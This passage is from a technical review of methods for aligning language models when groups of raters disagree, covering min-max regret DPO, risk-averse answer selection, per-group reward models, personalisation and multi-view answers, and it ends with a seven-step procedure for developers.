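A less extreme option is to maximise average value while limiting each group's losses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures gains and losses relative to tossing a coin between two responses. If only the direct and cautious answers are available, maximising the average means always being cautious, so group A loses 0.5 and group B gains 2. If the developer limits each group's loss to 0.2, the model gives the direct answer 30% of the time. With a limit of zero, it gives each answer half the time, which is also the maximin result.

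The limit applies to all questions together, so a group that loses on one topic can gain on another. This flexibility is attractive, but Wojtowicz and colleagues assume each group's values are known and are a weighted sum of known features of the responses.

Developers can also apply caution without retraining the language model. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, generate several candidate answers and pick the one with the highest value of

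$$V_\beta(y) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R(y)}\big],$$

where $R(y)$ is the satisfaction of a random rater. When $\beta$ is close to zero, this is the average, and when it is very large, it approaches the lowest value. In the example, the method picks the cautious answer at $\beta = 0.1$, the direct one at 1 and the mixed one at 3, so a setting that looks technical decides which group gets its way. Zou and colleagues report less disagreement at similar average quality. In deployment they estimate disagreement from a reward model's scores instead of asking several people, and standard reward models did poorly at recognising contested pairs in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

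Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similar approach on Anthropic's comparisons, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to provoke one. This fell to 13% with a model that predicted a range of scores for each answer and used the bottom 1% of that range, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The conflict came from different instructions to raters, but the result shows that worst-case scoring can reduce harm with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

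### Minimising the largest regret

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) combines several models into one using min–max regret. The method estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each of several hidden types, trains one DPO model per type, and repeats both steps. It then trains a single model on everyone's comparisons, giving more weight after each round to the types with the largest regret. A developer who has already identified the groups could skip the first stage.

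The test used two sets of simulated raters. One set answered questions according to opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and the other chose phrases that matched invented personalities.

| Method | Largest regret: country opinions | Largest regret: personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One DPO model for everyone | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mix of the separate models | 3.54 | 6.26 |

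For personalities, regret fell by only 17% compared with ordinary DPO. The improvement that Chidambaram and colleagues describe as almost a halving is relative to the equal mix. They computed regret from the separate models the method had trained, so the results depend on how well those models captured each type.

Min–max regret favours groups with intense preferences, whatever their size. In the three-answer example, it would choose the cautious answer even if B made up only 1% of raters. That may be right if a direct answer could seriously harm B's members, but the rule also rewards people for exaggerating their preferences.

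### Separate models and conditioning on the user

Several of these rules need a reward model for each group, and separate models could also give each group its own answer. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports that training separate reward models raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The evidence is weak, because the study used only 60 simulated raters and the pooled model did worse than guessing. The paper also attributes the gap to a majority dominating two minorities, although each of the three groups had 20 raters.

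Giving each group its preferred answer can do much better than any compromise. In the three-answer example, the average value would be 1.9, compared with 1.2 for giving everyone the cautious answer. Even if the system sometimes gives a user the other group's favourite by mistake, it still does better than the cautious answer as long as it identifies the user's group correctly at least 64% of the time.

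Asking users whether they want direct or cautious answers avoids most of the guesswork of inferring their preferences from past choices or demographics. Inferring preferences from past choices is hard. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from individual preferences in existing chatbot data, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* found that a small set of shared reward models can serve people better than a separate model for each user when labels are few. Inferring preferences from demographics risks stereotyping. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) caution in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model may change its answer when told a user's group without reflecting what members of that group prefer.

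Personalisation works only if people care mainly about their own answers. If B's members believe that software should never replace a doctor, giving them cautious answers while A gets direct ones won't satisfy them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that pairwise comparisons can miss views about a system's overall behaviour, such as a wish for equal treatment. A developer would have to ask about these views directly.

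### Answers that present several views

A model can explain the disagreement instead of choosing a side. If raters disagree about whether to wait or see a doctor, it might give the case for each. Wu and Bodhwani call this Overton pluralism and argue that it should be judged by whether people actually hold the views presented, not by how many the model can list. Only four of the 70 works they reviewed met their criteria for studying it with real human views, and none of the four did so for countries or subgroups. There is therefore little evidence on whether opposed groups of raters would both accept such answers.

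These answers are also longer, and length is the most common cause of disagreement in preference data. They are unsuitable when one view is factually wrong, and they don't help when a model has to act, for example by complying with or refusing a request.

A model could instead give each answer as often as people favour it, here 70% direct and 30% cautious. This amounts to picking a random rater and following that person's preference, so no rater can gain by misreporting. But matching the overall shares doesn't ensure that the right people get each answer. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where one chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall 50%.

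### Collecting what comparisons leave out

If the rules disagree, the developer may need a different kind of data, not just more of the same. With one comparison per person, the developer can't tell whether people are indifferent or evenly split, but Halpern and colleagues explain that two per person are enough under mild conditions.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can also help. In the personality experiment, where each person made one choice, accuracy for two exactly opposite types rose from 52% and 55% with two options to 58% for both with three. A model given the true types and plenty of data reached 76% and 77%, so recording who belongs to which group may help more than adding a third option.

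None of this shows how strongly raters feel if they always pick the option they value more. A developer could ask raters which of several disputed questions they would most like to win, although comparing strength of feeling between people would still require an assumption. Raters should also be able to say that they can't decide. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, allowing this answer considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences.

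When the budget is limited, the developer must also decide which groups to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) chooses feedback to maximise a weighted measure of the groups' welfare. It proves that the weights stop mattering once the measure puts enough emphasis on the worst-off group, provided the budget can meet every group's needs.

### From a flagged pair of groups to a change in training

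A developer who finds a negative cosine between two groups' gradients can proceed as follows:

1. Check the difference on held-out comparisons, using the groups' labels if they rated the same items. If the groups differ no more than randomly shuffled ones, leave the pooling alone. If there are too few comparisons to tell, collect more on shared items.
2. Look for causes other than values. Repeat some comparisons, clarify the instructions, and balance the responses for length and format. If the conflict disappears, correct the affected data and keep pooling.
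3. Decide what the raters are for on this question. If they stand in for the developer, write down the standard and relabel. If the question is factual, consult experts or weight raters by reliability. Continue only if the groups' values should count in their own right, and recruit a representative sample if the existing raters aren't one.
4. Train a reward model for each group and compare the winners under pooling, average value, maximin and min–max regret on new prompts. If they nearly always agree, leave the pooling alone. If they differ on one topic, change the training only for that topic.
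5. If the winner depends on how strongly people feel or which answers they find acceptable, collect that information before choosing a rule.
6. Decide whether everyone needs the same answer. If people care mainly about their own answers, let users choose. If the question allows discussion, consider presenting both views. Otherwise, choose one rule and publish the reasons for it, because adjusting the gradients during training can't remove the need to choose.
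7. Retrain, then ask new raters from both groups to compare the result with the pooled model. Keep the change only if the group it was meant to help prefers the new model and the other group's loss stays within a limit set before training.
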